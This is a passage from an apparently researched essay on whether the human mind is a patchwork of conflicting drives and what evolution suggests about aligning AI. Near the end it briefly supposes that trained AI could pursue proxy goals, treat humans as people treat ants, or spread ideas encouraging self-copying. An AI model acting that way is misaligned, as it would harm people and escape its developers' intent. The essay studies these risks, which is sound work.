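All four views start from the idea that the human mind is a patchwork, meaning both that it is badly designed and that it has many conflicting parts. Either claim can be true without the other. The human retina faces backwards, which leaves a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through it, but the parts of the eye don't conflict. Conversely, a court pits a prosecutor against a defence lawyer on purpose, because judges may learn more from an argument than from a single report.

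Two mathematical models suggest that conflict can be part of a good design for brains as well. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) found that under natural physiological limits, the best decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict, even though the whole system serves a single purpose. In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) compared populations whose mental modules were arranged hierarchically to populations whose modules were fully connected. The populations with hierarchical minds grew faster in the long run, and internal conflict persisted in those minds. These results don't show that any particular human conflict is useful.

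### Four explanations for one bias

Marcus's main evidence for bad design is that people make systematic mistakes. In *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, Collins objects that an apparent flaw in the mind has at least four possible explanations. It could be a kludge that resulted from path dependence, or an adaptation that looks odd but solves a recurring problem. It could also be a trade-off, where improving one feature would make another worse, or a mismatch, where a strategy that once worked now backfires in a modern environment.

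One of the disputed biases is men's tendency to overestimate how sexually interested women are in them. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss explained it in 2000 as an adaptation to unequal costs. Suppose a man thinks there is a probability $p$ that a woman is interested. Approaching her gains him $B$ if he is right and costs him $C$ if he is wrong, so it pays on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

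If $B$ is 9 and $C$ is 1, he should approach whenever $p$ is above 0.1, although most approaches at such low odds will fail. A man who missed real opportunities left fewer descendants than one who sometimes embarrassed himself.

This explains why men might act on weak evidence, but not why they would mistake it for strong evidence. A man who correctly put the chance at 15% would also approach. Inflating the estimate is a roundabout way to get the same behaviour, and it may have evolved because beliefs were easier to adjust than the rule for acting on them. In that case, the bias would be both an adaptation and a kludge.

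A trade-off could also produce the bias. Without better clues, anyone who judges interest from smiles and glances can miss fewer real signals only by accepting more false ones. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, describe trade-offs between desirable properties, such as speed and accuracy, as ubiquitous. The mismatch explanation would be that the bias did little harm in a band of a few dozen people who knew one another well, but leads to mistakes in a city where shop assistants smile at everyone.

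Researchers could test these explanations against one another. If the bias evolved because missing real interest was worse than making a mistaken approach, it should shrink where a mistaken approach is dangerous. If it is a trade-off, men who learn to avoid it should miss real interest more often. If it is a mismatch, it should cause less trouble in small communities. Collins complains that Marcus rarely makes such comparisons and usually infers a kludge from the error alone. He adds that several experiments Marcus relied on have since failed to replicate, including one in which words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly.

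### The case for good engineering

The strongest claims that the mind is well designed come from Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In *Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain* (1995), they argue that natural selection is the only known natural process that builds complex working parts. They accept that these parts are not perfect, but argue that selection tends to keep the best of the variants that appear, and that so many appear over evolutionary time that the results are "superlatively well engineered".

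Tooby and Cosmides' main example is vision. A red apple looks red at noon and at dusk, although it reflects quite different light, and the brain needs specialised machinery to correct for this. They say that to be fair, we should compare brains and machines on problems our ancestors faced, not on modern ones such as chess. They also think critics should build something better before calling an adaptation poorly designed.

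That challenge was harder to meet in 1995, when no machine came close to human sight or speech recognition, than it is today. It is also too demanding, because someone can recognise a blind spot as a flaw without being able to build an eye. Octopus eyes have no blind spot, though the vertebrate arrangement may have advantages that would make it a trade-off.

Tooby and Cosmides deny that the mind is badly designed but accept that it has many parts. They expect it to resemble a confederation of hundreds or thousands of specialised computers. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, Cosmides and Tooby (2006) compare the mind to an office computer, which has separate programs for spreadsheets and writing because no single program would do both well. One of their examples is the feeling that incest between siblings is wrong. Its strength depends partly on how long someone lived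 with an older sibling of the opposite sex during childhood, which would have been a good clue to kinship among our ancestors. People often keep the feeling even after every reason they give for it has failed.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends the mind's heuristics differently, arguing that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex method, as well as quicker. To guess which of two cities is larger, a rule called "take the best" uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as whether one is a capital. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 real-world problems against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression fitted the cases it had learned from better, by 77% to 75%, but the simple rule predicted new cases better, by 71% to 68%.

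The simple rule won because a method that estimates many weights from a few examples also fits the random quirks of those examples. A rule that estimates less is less prone to this error. It can still fail badly if the best clue changes, so Gigerenzer's argument depends on people using the right rule for the situation.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a more general standard, which takes the cost of thinking into account. A person's best heuristic, $h^*$, is the one that gives the highest value after subtracting that cost:

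$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of thinking}]\right)$$

The options are limited to heuristics that a human brain can carry out. Suppose carefully comparing every flat leads to a choice worth 10 but takes time and effort worth 4, while taking the first acceptable flat leads to a choice worth 9 and takes time and effort worth 1. The careful method has a net value of 6 and the quick one 8, so settling for a slightly worse flat is the better policy. Lieder and Griffiths think people don't need to do this calculation themselves, because evolution and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions.

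The evidence on whether people meet this standard is mixed. Lieder and Griffiths report experiments in which people judged whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right. People took longer and gathered more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how well people use their limited resources overall.

Their approach is also hard to refute, because researchers may respond to a failed prediction by revising their assumptions about the brain's limits. With enough freedom to choose those limits, they could make almost any mistake look like the best that a brain with those limits could do. Lieder and Griffiths therefore treat the standard as a method for discovering how the mind works, and do not claim to have proved that people are rational. Their work makes it harder to infer from an error that the brain is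 badly designed, but doesn't rule it out.

### Is Marcus attacking a straw man?

Marcus replies that good parts need not add up to a good whole, which is logically correct. More recently, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that limited capacity alone does not explain people's everyday failures of memory. A defender of human memory can answer that it should be judged on the problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way home and keeping track of who had helped them.

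Some limits on memory might even help. Collins describes a 1993 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network to learn grammatical relationships. With a large memory from the start, the network failed to learn the core concepts. It learned more when Elman made it forget everything after a few words and then gradually increased its memory. Young children's short memories may help them learn language in a similar way, though this would not explain why adults forget where they parked.

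Reviewers accused Marcus of attacking a position nobody held. Liddle and Shackelford (2009), in *The Human Mind Isn't Perfect*, point out that he quoted Tooby and Cosmides on superb engineering but ignored their statement that selection chooses only among the designs that actually appear. Superb engineering also does not mean perfection. A hard disk stores information far more reliably than a brain, but it is designed to last only about five years.

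Liddle and Shackelford doubt that perfection is a meaningful standard for a mind or an organ. They ask why a perfect eye, if it has no blind spot, shouldn't also have X-ray vision and fire lasers. They add that Marcus often gives the same kind of explanation as the people he criticises. For instance, he suggests that people favour the present over the future because our ancestors could not count on surviving to enjoy a delayed reward, which would make impatience an adaptation.

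The anthropologist Greg Downey is more sympathetic. In *Review of Marcus' 'Kluge'*, he reports that Annie Murphy Paul also made the straw man charge in the New York Times. But he considers the kludge idea a useful corrective, because people who constantly talk about selection "designing" an organ tend to forget that many organs now do jobs they did not evolve to do.

The critics are right that Marcus exaggerated the disagreement. Liddle and Shackelford themselves conclude that every adaptation is to some degree a kludge, because evolution built it from whatever was available. But if the word applies to a hawk's eye as well as to human memory, it describes how the mind arose and gives us very little information about how well the mind works.

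### How the brain chooses an action

The claim that the mind has many parts in conflict rests on different evidence. An animal's systems for feeding and for defence sometimes need the same muscles for different purposes. Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to settle such conflicts. At rest, they constantly inhibit movement. When one action is selected, they lift the inhibition on that action and maintain or increase it on the others.

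Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, tested a model of this process in a small robot. In the model, the share of action $i$'s command that gets through is

$$e_i = 1 - \frac{y_i}{c},$$

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Here $y_i$ is the current inhibition on the action, and $c$ is the inhibition when no action is competing. If the inhibition on turning left falls to half its resting level, half of the command to turn left gets through. If it rises above the resting level, none does.

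The robot imitated a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. Its "fear" kept it near the walls at first and faded with time, while its "hunger" grew until it carried a small cylinder to one of the lit corners. The robot had five possible actions, such as following a wall or picking up a cylinder, and each calculated its own priority from the sensors and the two drives. An action already under way could raise its own priority, which kept the robot from switching back and forth between two closely matched options.

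The result depended heavily on the level of simulated dopamine, a chemical that affects how easily the basal ganglia release an action. When the level was too low, the robot moved slowly or could not start moving. When it was too high, the robot partly carried out actions that had lost the competition, which distorted its movements. At the right level, hunger and fear could compete and still produce orderly behaviour.

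Other experiments complicate this account. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* (2023) reports that in mice choosing between options, one of the pathways that restrain actions in the model can help or hinder a choice, depending on its inputs and the state of the network. Báez-Cordero, Ortega-Romero and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* that output from rats' basal ganglia closely followed the position and speed of their movements, which a simple "go" or "stop" signal would not do. The basal ganglia may therefore help to control an action as well as select it.

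None of this shows that an animal has conflicting goals. A chess program also compares moves it cannot make at the same time, and all of them serve the goal of winning. The robot's hunger and fear are a better example of conflicting goals, because moving into the open helps it satisfy its hunger but increases its fear.

### When a habit outlasts its purpose

The brain also seems to have several ways of deciding how to get the same thing. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described two of them. A planning system works out what each action will lead to. It is flexible but slow, and it becomes unreliable when there are many steps to consider. A habit system looks up an action value learned from past rewards, which is quick, but the stored value can be out of date. Daw and his colleagues proposed that the brain follows whichever system's estimates are less uncertain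 at the time.

Their model explained a well-known experiment. Researchers train rats to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with an illness. When they give the rats the lever again, without food, rats with moderate training press it much less, but rats with very long training often keep pressing. The planning system predicts that pressing leads to food the rat no longer wants, while the habit system still uses the value that pressing had during training.

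Innate responses can disagree with both systems. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food cup moved in the same direction as they did, but twice as fast, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. The chicks had great difficulty learning this and kept chasing the cup.

People also combine simpler and more complicated methods. *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* found that the choices of people trying to avoid starving in a game reflected a mixture of a heuristic and the best possible strategy. Brain scans showed activity associated with discrepancies between the two. The mixture may be sensible, since working out the best strategy takes time and effort.

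These experiments are good evidence that animals have several decision systems, but weaker evidence that they have several values. The chicks wanted food and had a bad method of getting it. The rat's habit was a leftover estimate of what the lever was worth, and the rat needn't have wanted the spoiled food. An agent with only one goal could behave the same way.

### Does the brain use a single scale?

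A mind with many drives could still be fairly orderly if it scored every option on a common scale, with each drive simply contributing to the score. A tired, hungry person might score sleep at 6 and dinner at 7, and so choose dinner. Without a common scale, the choice might depend on which system gets control first, or on which options the person happens to compare.

In a 2012 review, the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain does have a common scale. They pointed to brain scans in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, rose with how much people wanted things as different as food and money. To choose between a snack and some cash, the brain could then compare two levels of activity in the same region.

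Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed this in 2021. They argued that brain activity that rises with value may reflect something else that also rises with value, such as attention or preparation to act. They also pointed out that a brain can learn which action to take without calculating what any option is worth. A person who always orders the same coffee may seem to be maximising a value, but could simply have learned to order that coffee.

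The model that Prescott and colleagues put in their robot sits between these positions. It uses a "common currency" to choose between actions, but such a shared scale need not measure what the animal values. The currency in this model is salience, or how strongly an action competes for control of the body. A sudden bang can be highly salient without being worth anything, and the researchers set the weights that determined each action's salience by hand.

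An earlier study, *Are Risky Choices Actually Guided by a Compensatory Process?* (2011), tested whether people choose between gambles by weighing everything up, so that a large prize can make up for a low chance of winning it. It compared people's ordinary choices with choices based on judging each gamble's overall value. Activity linked to inner conflict was less pronounced when people judged overall value, which hints that they don't do this when they choose normally. The dispute remains open, partly because a common scale and a set of well-adjusted rules can lead to the same choices.

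### There is no reptile underneath

The most popular picture of the mind as a patchwork is wrong about anatomy. In the twentieth century the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that people have a reptile brain for instinct, an early mammal brain for emotion and a newer brain for reason. As Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* recounts, he thought each had its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. According to McGill OSS's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, the astronomer Carl Sagan is partly to blame for how widely people still believe his theory.

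MacLean assigned the basal ganglia to the reptile brain, but the earliest jawed fish already had them, long before reptiles existed. Font explains in *Reptiles* that reptile brains have the same major subdivisions as those of all other vertebrates, so they aren't missing the upper layers either. We also share a common ancestor with lizards rather than descending from them, and both lines have been evolving ever since.

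Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, criticise psychologists for repeating two mistaken ideas that neurobiologists discarded long ago. One is that evolution added new brain structures on top of old ones. The other is that these additions gave animals more complex abilities, such as flexible behaviour and language. Evolution mostly changed the size, connections and uses of parts that were already there.

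This is a problem for Marcus, who explains many errors as conflicts between an "ancestral reflexive system" and a newer deliberative one. People may well have fast and slow ways of thinking, but a fast process is not necessarily an old one. For example, drivers brake at red lights by reflex, and that reflex cannot be older than traffic lights. Liddle and Shackelford also suspect that two systems are too few, and that each of Marcus's systems contains several adaptations that sometimes conflict.

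The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has proposed a different history, which starts with the simple control loops of early animals. These loops linked sensing directly to moving, as when an animal swims until it finds food and then stops to eat. Over time, evolution divided and specialised them, so that separate circuits came to handle actions such as approaching, escaping and reaching. The cortex expanded as part of these loops, not as a separate system controlling them. On this account, deciding what to do and controlling how to do it were never separate stages.

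Experiments by Cisek's group fit this view. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, they note that animals often have to decide while they are already moving, as a footballer does. According to *Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on the study, several possible actions can stay active in the brain's motor areas while the animal deliberates. Signals from the basal ganglia then add urgency, and the competition between the actions intensifies until one wins. The same network of neurons then controls the movement. Actions compete in this account as they do in the robot model, but the basal ganglia play a smaller part in the choice.

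In Cisek's account, brain evolution is still path-dependent, because each new circuit is a modified version of an old one. The brain is more like a town whose streets follow medieval cattle tracks than like an onion. The town's whole layout reflects its history, and the old part is not a separate town underneath the new one.

### The version of the premise that survives

The evidence supports the claim that the mind has many partly independent systems, shaped by path dependence, that can conflict over methods or goals. The case that the mind is badly designed is much weaker. It falls short of what an engineer could imagine, but nobody has shown that it falls far short of the best mind that could run on the same tissue and energy.

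Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the brain to be a patchwork. It requires only that selection for fitness produced creatures that want things other than fitness, which would be true even if every human drive were superbly engineered. The shard theorists don't need the brain to be a patchwork either, because a good learning system could also produce many competing values.

The human case gives less support to Sohl-Dickstein's prediction. A brain with conflicting parts also has ways to stop them from interfering with one another, so conflict alone does not imply erratic behaviour. Livnat and Pippenger's work offers some encouragement to researchers who want to give AI systems several drives, because conflict can be part of a good design. But such systems would need a counterpart to the basal ganglia, and the robot with too much simulated dopamine behaved badly even though its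 drives had not changed.

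## Did the patchwork make human values robust or fragile?

A mind with many partly independent drives might keep its values better than a simpler mind, because the other drives remain when one goes wrong, but it also has more drives that can go wrong. Human history gives some support to both ideas. Human values have been persistent, since people still want most of what their ancestors wanted. Their fidelity is poor, however, because pursuing those things no longer spreads people's genes nearly as well as it could. The evidence on error tolerance and repeatability is thinner, and much of it may reflect how people live together rather than how their minds work.

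### Old drives in new surroundings

Pessimists such as Yudkowsky treat genetic fitness as the target of selection, and contraception as a sign that people have abandoned that target. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects that selection never had one fixed target. In his view, it favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours each.

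Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets more of them mate. In his example, each copy of the gene variant for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the variant for dark wings leaves 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones took over again when the air got cleaner. Sotala therefore asks whether people still pursue the particular things selection favoured in their ancestors, such as sex and caring for children, and he thinks they mostly do.

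Sotala also denies that contraception broke a simple link between sex and descendants. Newborns die without care, so people always needed a desire to raise children as well as a desire for sex. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, often limited their families by killing or abandoning newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, whose children soon become useful workers, have larger families. Sotala argues that people have always weighed children against other things they want. In a 2022 study he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them, while the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

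A commenter replied that the colour selection favours in moths can change, but always because moths hidden from birds leave more offspring, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the real target than any colour is. Sotala responded by separating two versions of the pessimists' argument. He accepts the weak version, in which a drive keeps working even after its effects have changed, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. He rejects the strong version, in which human history gives us reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. His evidence supports persistence, but even the weak version makes fidelity a problem.

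In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight scored how strongly modern people still pursue each of seven drives, with 10 meaning as strongly as in our evolutionary past. The scores are one writer's judgement, and dynomight calls them made-up numbers.

| Drive | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water, warmth | 9.5 | People avoid starving but often eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People could do more about risks such as traffic |
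| Friends and family | 6 | Television and other substitutes compete |
| Status | 10 | Interest has not faded |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers some substitutes |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Hard to compare with life in a tribal band |
| Raising children | 7 | Births are falling, but many people go to great lengths to have a child |

The average is 8.2. This kind of exercise is easy to rig, as dynomight points out. Someone who included "watching short videos" as a drive could report that evolution had succeeded very well. To avoid this, dynomight used a list that psychologists had based on how each drive contributes to reproduction. The scores still depend on guesses about how much our ancestors cared about friendship or marriage.

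### Would people choose artificial bliss?

A harder test of persistence is to offer people the feelings their drives normally lead to, without the things themselves. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved, while they lay connected to it. He expected most people to refuse to use it. The surveys described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* suggest he was right. In one by Dan Weijers, 84% of people refused, and in another, which used a shorter description of the machine, 71% did.

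Small changes to the question change people's answers. When researchers replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change what they perceive, 53% accepted. Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had most of his good experiences there, and according to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5% of 82 people said he should choose the machine. In a third study, people who imagined they were already connected were less likely to choose reality. Some refusals therefore seem to come from attachment to one's present life, whatever it is, rather than to reality.

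About a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey ignored the terms of the question, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned people who needed them. One philosopher in a later study said that his girlfriend would be sad. Philosophers try to exclude such answers because Nozick's question is about what is good for the person who plugs in. But these answers are some of the most useful evidence of persistence, because someone who turns down a lifetime of bliss for a girlfriend's sake has at least one drive that outweighs pleasure.

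Most respondents in these surveys were students, and none had to turn down a real machine. Food and drugs are less complete substitutes than Nozick's machine, but people encounter them every day.

### Drives that miss their old targets

In a 2019 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, Kevin Hall and colleagues gave 20 adults ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for another two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. On the processed diet, they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained nearly a kilogram. Their appetite worked as it always had, but it had evolved among foods that nobody had designed to be eaten quickly and in large amounts.

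Reproduction is a starker example of low fidelity. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that a man with one or two children could father hundreds more by donating sperm, for little more than the cost of travel. That would raise his reproductive success by more than 10,000%, compared with an advantage of about 5% for the ability to digest milk as an adult, one of the strongest known cases of selection in humans. Yet hardly any men do this. Our ancestors had no sperm banks, so no drive to use them could evolve, and knowing about the opportunity doesn't create one.

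Birth rates are a less extreme example. In 2023 a participant in a related debate put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, a little above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and noted that many rich countries were below that level. Most people with small families could raise more children but prefer to spend the time and money on other things.

### How drugs exploit the decision system

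Addiction shows how a patchwork can fail in several places. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) identifies ten vulnerabilities in the systems animals use to make decisions. For example, a drug can shift the level of some chemical that the body tries to maintain, or imitate the brain's signals of pleasure. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) adds cases that involve no special chemistry. A teenager who starts smoking because he thinks it will make him attractive is planning sensibly from a false belief. Redish concludes that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, so treatment should depend on which of them affect a particular person.

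One of these causes involves learning from surprise. Someone who pays a drinks machine for one can and gets two will be keener to use it next time, but someone who gets the expected can has nothing to learn. In the standard model, the brain's estimate of an action's value, $V$, changes according to

$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the result and the estimate, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Bursts of dopamine seem to signal $\delta$. In 2004 Redish proposed that some drugs add dopamine of their own, which the brain cannot learn to expect. If the reward comes at once, his formula simplifies to

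$$\delta = \max(R - V + D,\; D),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $D$ is the drug's extra dopamine. Suppose $R$ is 10, $D$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The value of an ordinary reward of 10 stops rising when it reaches 10. The value of the drug goes on rising by 1 with every dose, so in time it will outweigh anything else.

Experiments suggest that this happens to some animals but not to most. Normally, a rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn nothing about a tone added later, because the food is no longer a surprise. If a drug always produces a surprise signal, rats should learn about the tone when the reward is a drug. In a 2014 experiment with nicotine, most rats did not. Only the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine learned about the tone, and even they learned nothing about it when the reward was food.

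Most people who use drugs don't lose control of their use either. Redish also describes rats that would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, which suggests that they valued cocaine more. But the same rats reliably chose saccharin when offered both. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. In a later study, a minority of rats chose cocaine over the alternative. Drugs can therefore exploit weaknesses in the decision system, but in most animals those weaknesses don't override the rest of the system.

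### Did evolution succeed after all?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, rejects the idea that humans are a failure by evolution's standards. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that success should be judged by the result for the species, and estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to turn animals against reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of other clever species that had stopped having offspring, and nobody has found any. He doesn't count the many individuals who remain childless as evidence against his view, because evolution works by trying variations, most of which fail.

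His critics replied that he was using the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whether or not the species benefits. One critic imagined a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread, even if the species eventually dies out. Selection doesn't favour large populations as such, so the size of the human population can't show that people's aims match what selection favours. The missing ruins are weak evidence too, since intelligence like ours may be rare.

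Another objection is that two goals can favor the same actions for a long time, then favor different ones once an agent has more power. Farming and medicine helped people feed and protect their children, so for most of history greater ability also meant more descendants. Contraception then let people have sex without having children. If people could one day copy their minds onto computers, they might give up DNA altogether. Cannell answered that this hasn't happened yet, so it can't count as evidence that evolution failed. That is fair, but it also limits his own argument, because the success of humans so far can't show what they would do with much greater powers.

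### How much error can a society absorb?

One way to judge error tolerance is to look at how much people's values already differ. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on a bargaining game they had run in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian forest, to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Ideas of a fair share can evidently vary a good deal without making community life impossible.

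A lack of empathy is a larger difference. In a 2021 review, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, a condition marked by little empathy or remorse. Using only studies based on the strictest clinical checklist, they put the figure at 1.2%. Either way, every large society includes many such people, and most societies cope, partly because one person can do only limited harm before neighbours, employers or the police intervene. The same societies might not survive giving one person with bad values unlimited power.

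*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that human values turned out well, since most people would not kill everyone else for perfect bliss. But it concedes that no one has yet been able to kill everyone, and that a few people who gained great power killed a large share of those alive at the time. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile concerns an agent with nobody to restrain it, so everyday tolerance between people does not refute it.

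The way people treat animals is closer to that case and less reassuring. One commenter on the essay observes that people are consistently nice to one another but not to weaker creatures, and that very few people are vegan. If an AI treated humans the way most people treat ants, humans would have reason to worry.

Another commenter was more hopeful. Suppose one person in 1,000 is as kind to the weak as we would want an AI to be. Narrowing the group to that person takes about ten halvings, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Even if only one person in 100 million were kind enough, it would take about 27. This suggests that a fairly small change in how people learn their values could make them much kinder. But everyone in the group already has human drives and a human upbringing, so the calculation can't show how far an AI would have to change.

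### Would history produce the same values twice?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that every path through history would have ended slavery, which amounts to claiming that its abolition has low repeatability. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that belief in a God who made everyone may also have helped Christianity spread, because it gave believers a reason to save the souls of distant strangers by persuasion or force. The moral idea may therefore owe some of its success to whatever makes a religion spread. They also point out that nobody really knows whether a society can keep such ideals for a century or two without a deeply held religion.

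This reading is somewhat persuasive, but Christianity also coexisted with slavery for many centuries, and slaveholders quoted the Bible in their defence, so the religion can't have been enough by itself. It may not have been necessary everywhere either. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and they did not need a theory about all human souls to want it. Wanting freedom for oneself is different from wanting it for everyone, though, and nobody can rerun history without Christianity to see what would happen.

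Some values are probably more repeatable than others. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, distinguish innate incentives, such as food and pain, from incentives that people acquire in a particular society. In one experiment they describe, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs made no difference to how well they did. After the children watched others receive discs, the discs improved their performance, apparently because they had come to want what the other children were getting.

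Rigoli and Lennon think that societies acquire values in similar ways. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience could come to value obedience for its own sake, and his children could copy that value from him. When living conditions change, new rewards and punishments change people's values, but imitation slows the change. If this is right, a second human history might produce the same hunger and desire for company but quite different views about obedience or equality. However, Rigoli and Lennon assume that innate incentives are the same in every culture, so their theory isn't evidence for this.

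Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an engineer who wanted to create a species that reliably pursued one particular result would be alarmed to see its members disagree as much as people do. This alarm is reasonable even if the members get on well, because an AI developer, like the engineer, needs to know in advance what a training method will produce.

### Many drives, or many neighbours?

None of this shows that the patchwork itself is responsible. The best evidence that several drives protect one another comes from research on addiction. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* (Hogarth and Field, 2020) reviewed 27 studies in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward, such as food or money. In all 27, more dependent users chose the drug more often. They were not reliably worse at responding when researchers made the drug less attractive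 or more costly, which counts against the theory that addiction is mainly a habit that ignores its consequences. Hogarth and Field conclude that vulnerability to addiction depends on how much a person values the drug compared with the alternatives.

This would explain why people often recover when they gain other rewarding things to do. It may also explain why paying people to stay off drugs helps. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* proposes that the payment works by giving them a definite alternative, available soon, which makes them stop and think. A creature with only one drive would have no alternative. However, the 27 studies mostly compared people at a single time, so they can't show whether valuing a drug too highly causes dependence or results from it.

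Having many drives also has drawbacks. A drug or a food company can exploit each one, and the drives compete with one another. Sotala attributes childlessness to this competition, since people who care about children also care about other things. Unlike researchers who want to give AI several competing drives, he suggests that an AI trained to care about human values and nothing else might stay truer to its training than people have to theirs. He warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with evolution, and his suggestion assumes that the training would reward the right thing throughout.

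Culture could explain much of why people still have children. Many do so partly because their parents raised them to see children as part of a good life, and dynomight expects that people raised to find babies embarrassing would have fewer. This is worrying for AI because, if AI systems exchanged ideas with each other, the ideas that spread best might be those that encouraged the systems to copy themselves, whatever their developers had intended.

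Institutions and a rough balance of power could explain much of human kindness. People mostly deal with others who can return a favour, refuse to cooperate or fight back, and who will still be there tomorrow, so being decent is in their own interest. Several commenters on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* doubt that this would carry over to an AI that could easily outwit everyone around it. One of the more optimistic commenters replied that kindness must also come from something in the way people learn, which researchers could study and copy even if the conditions that produced it never return.

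To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one factor and keep the others fixed. Children adopted into another culture keep their inborn drives but grow up with different customs, so any values they share with their birth families but not with their new neighbours are more likely to come from the drives. People who suddenly gain power over others keep their drives and upbringing, so if they become cruel, equality of power was much of what had restrained them. Both comparisons are imperfect, because families don't adopt at random and people who seek power may be unusual to begin with.

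Simulations would allow more control. Researchers could build agents with one drive and agents with several, and place each kind among equals or among much weaker neighbours. If having several drives makes an agent moderate, the agents with several should leave weaker neighbours enough to live on even when nothing forces them to. If moderation depends on equality instead, both kinds should behave well among equals and badly among the weak. Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents with four needs, but each agent lived alone, so their results can't settle this question.

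## Is training a network like evolving a brain?

How much we can learn about AI from human values depends on how closely training resembles the process that produced those values. The argument for a close resemblance is that natural selection and gradient descent both improve performance by small local steps, without planning ahead, and keep whatever works. On this view, since evolution gave people a patchwork of proxies instead of a desire for genetic fitness, training should give an AI a similar patchwork instead of the goal its developers intended.

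In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the blogger peralice (2026) summarizes the usual version of this argument, which assumes that developers make AI "in a similar way" to how evolution made people. Most of the dispute is about whether the two processes are similar.

### Small steps without a plan

The premise about small steps has mathematical support. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple kind of artificial evolution. A program adds a small random number, with variance $\sigma^2$, to every weight in a network. If the error $L$ doesn't rise, the program keeps the change. If the error rises by $\Delta L$, the program keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the selection is. For very small mutations, the weights on average follow

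$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L(w).$$

On average, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, although the program never calculates a gradient. A single run deviates randomly from this average path.

The proof covers one network mutating alone, not more elaborate schemes with whole populations. It also assumes that mutations change the weights, whereas real mutations change genes, which affect how a brain grows. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that evolution and training differ mainly because one relies on chance and the other on calculation, and a bigger difference is in what they adjust.

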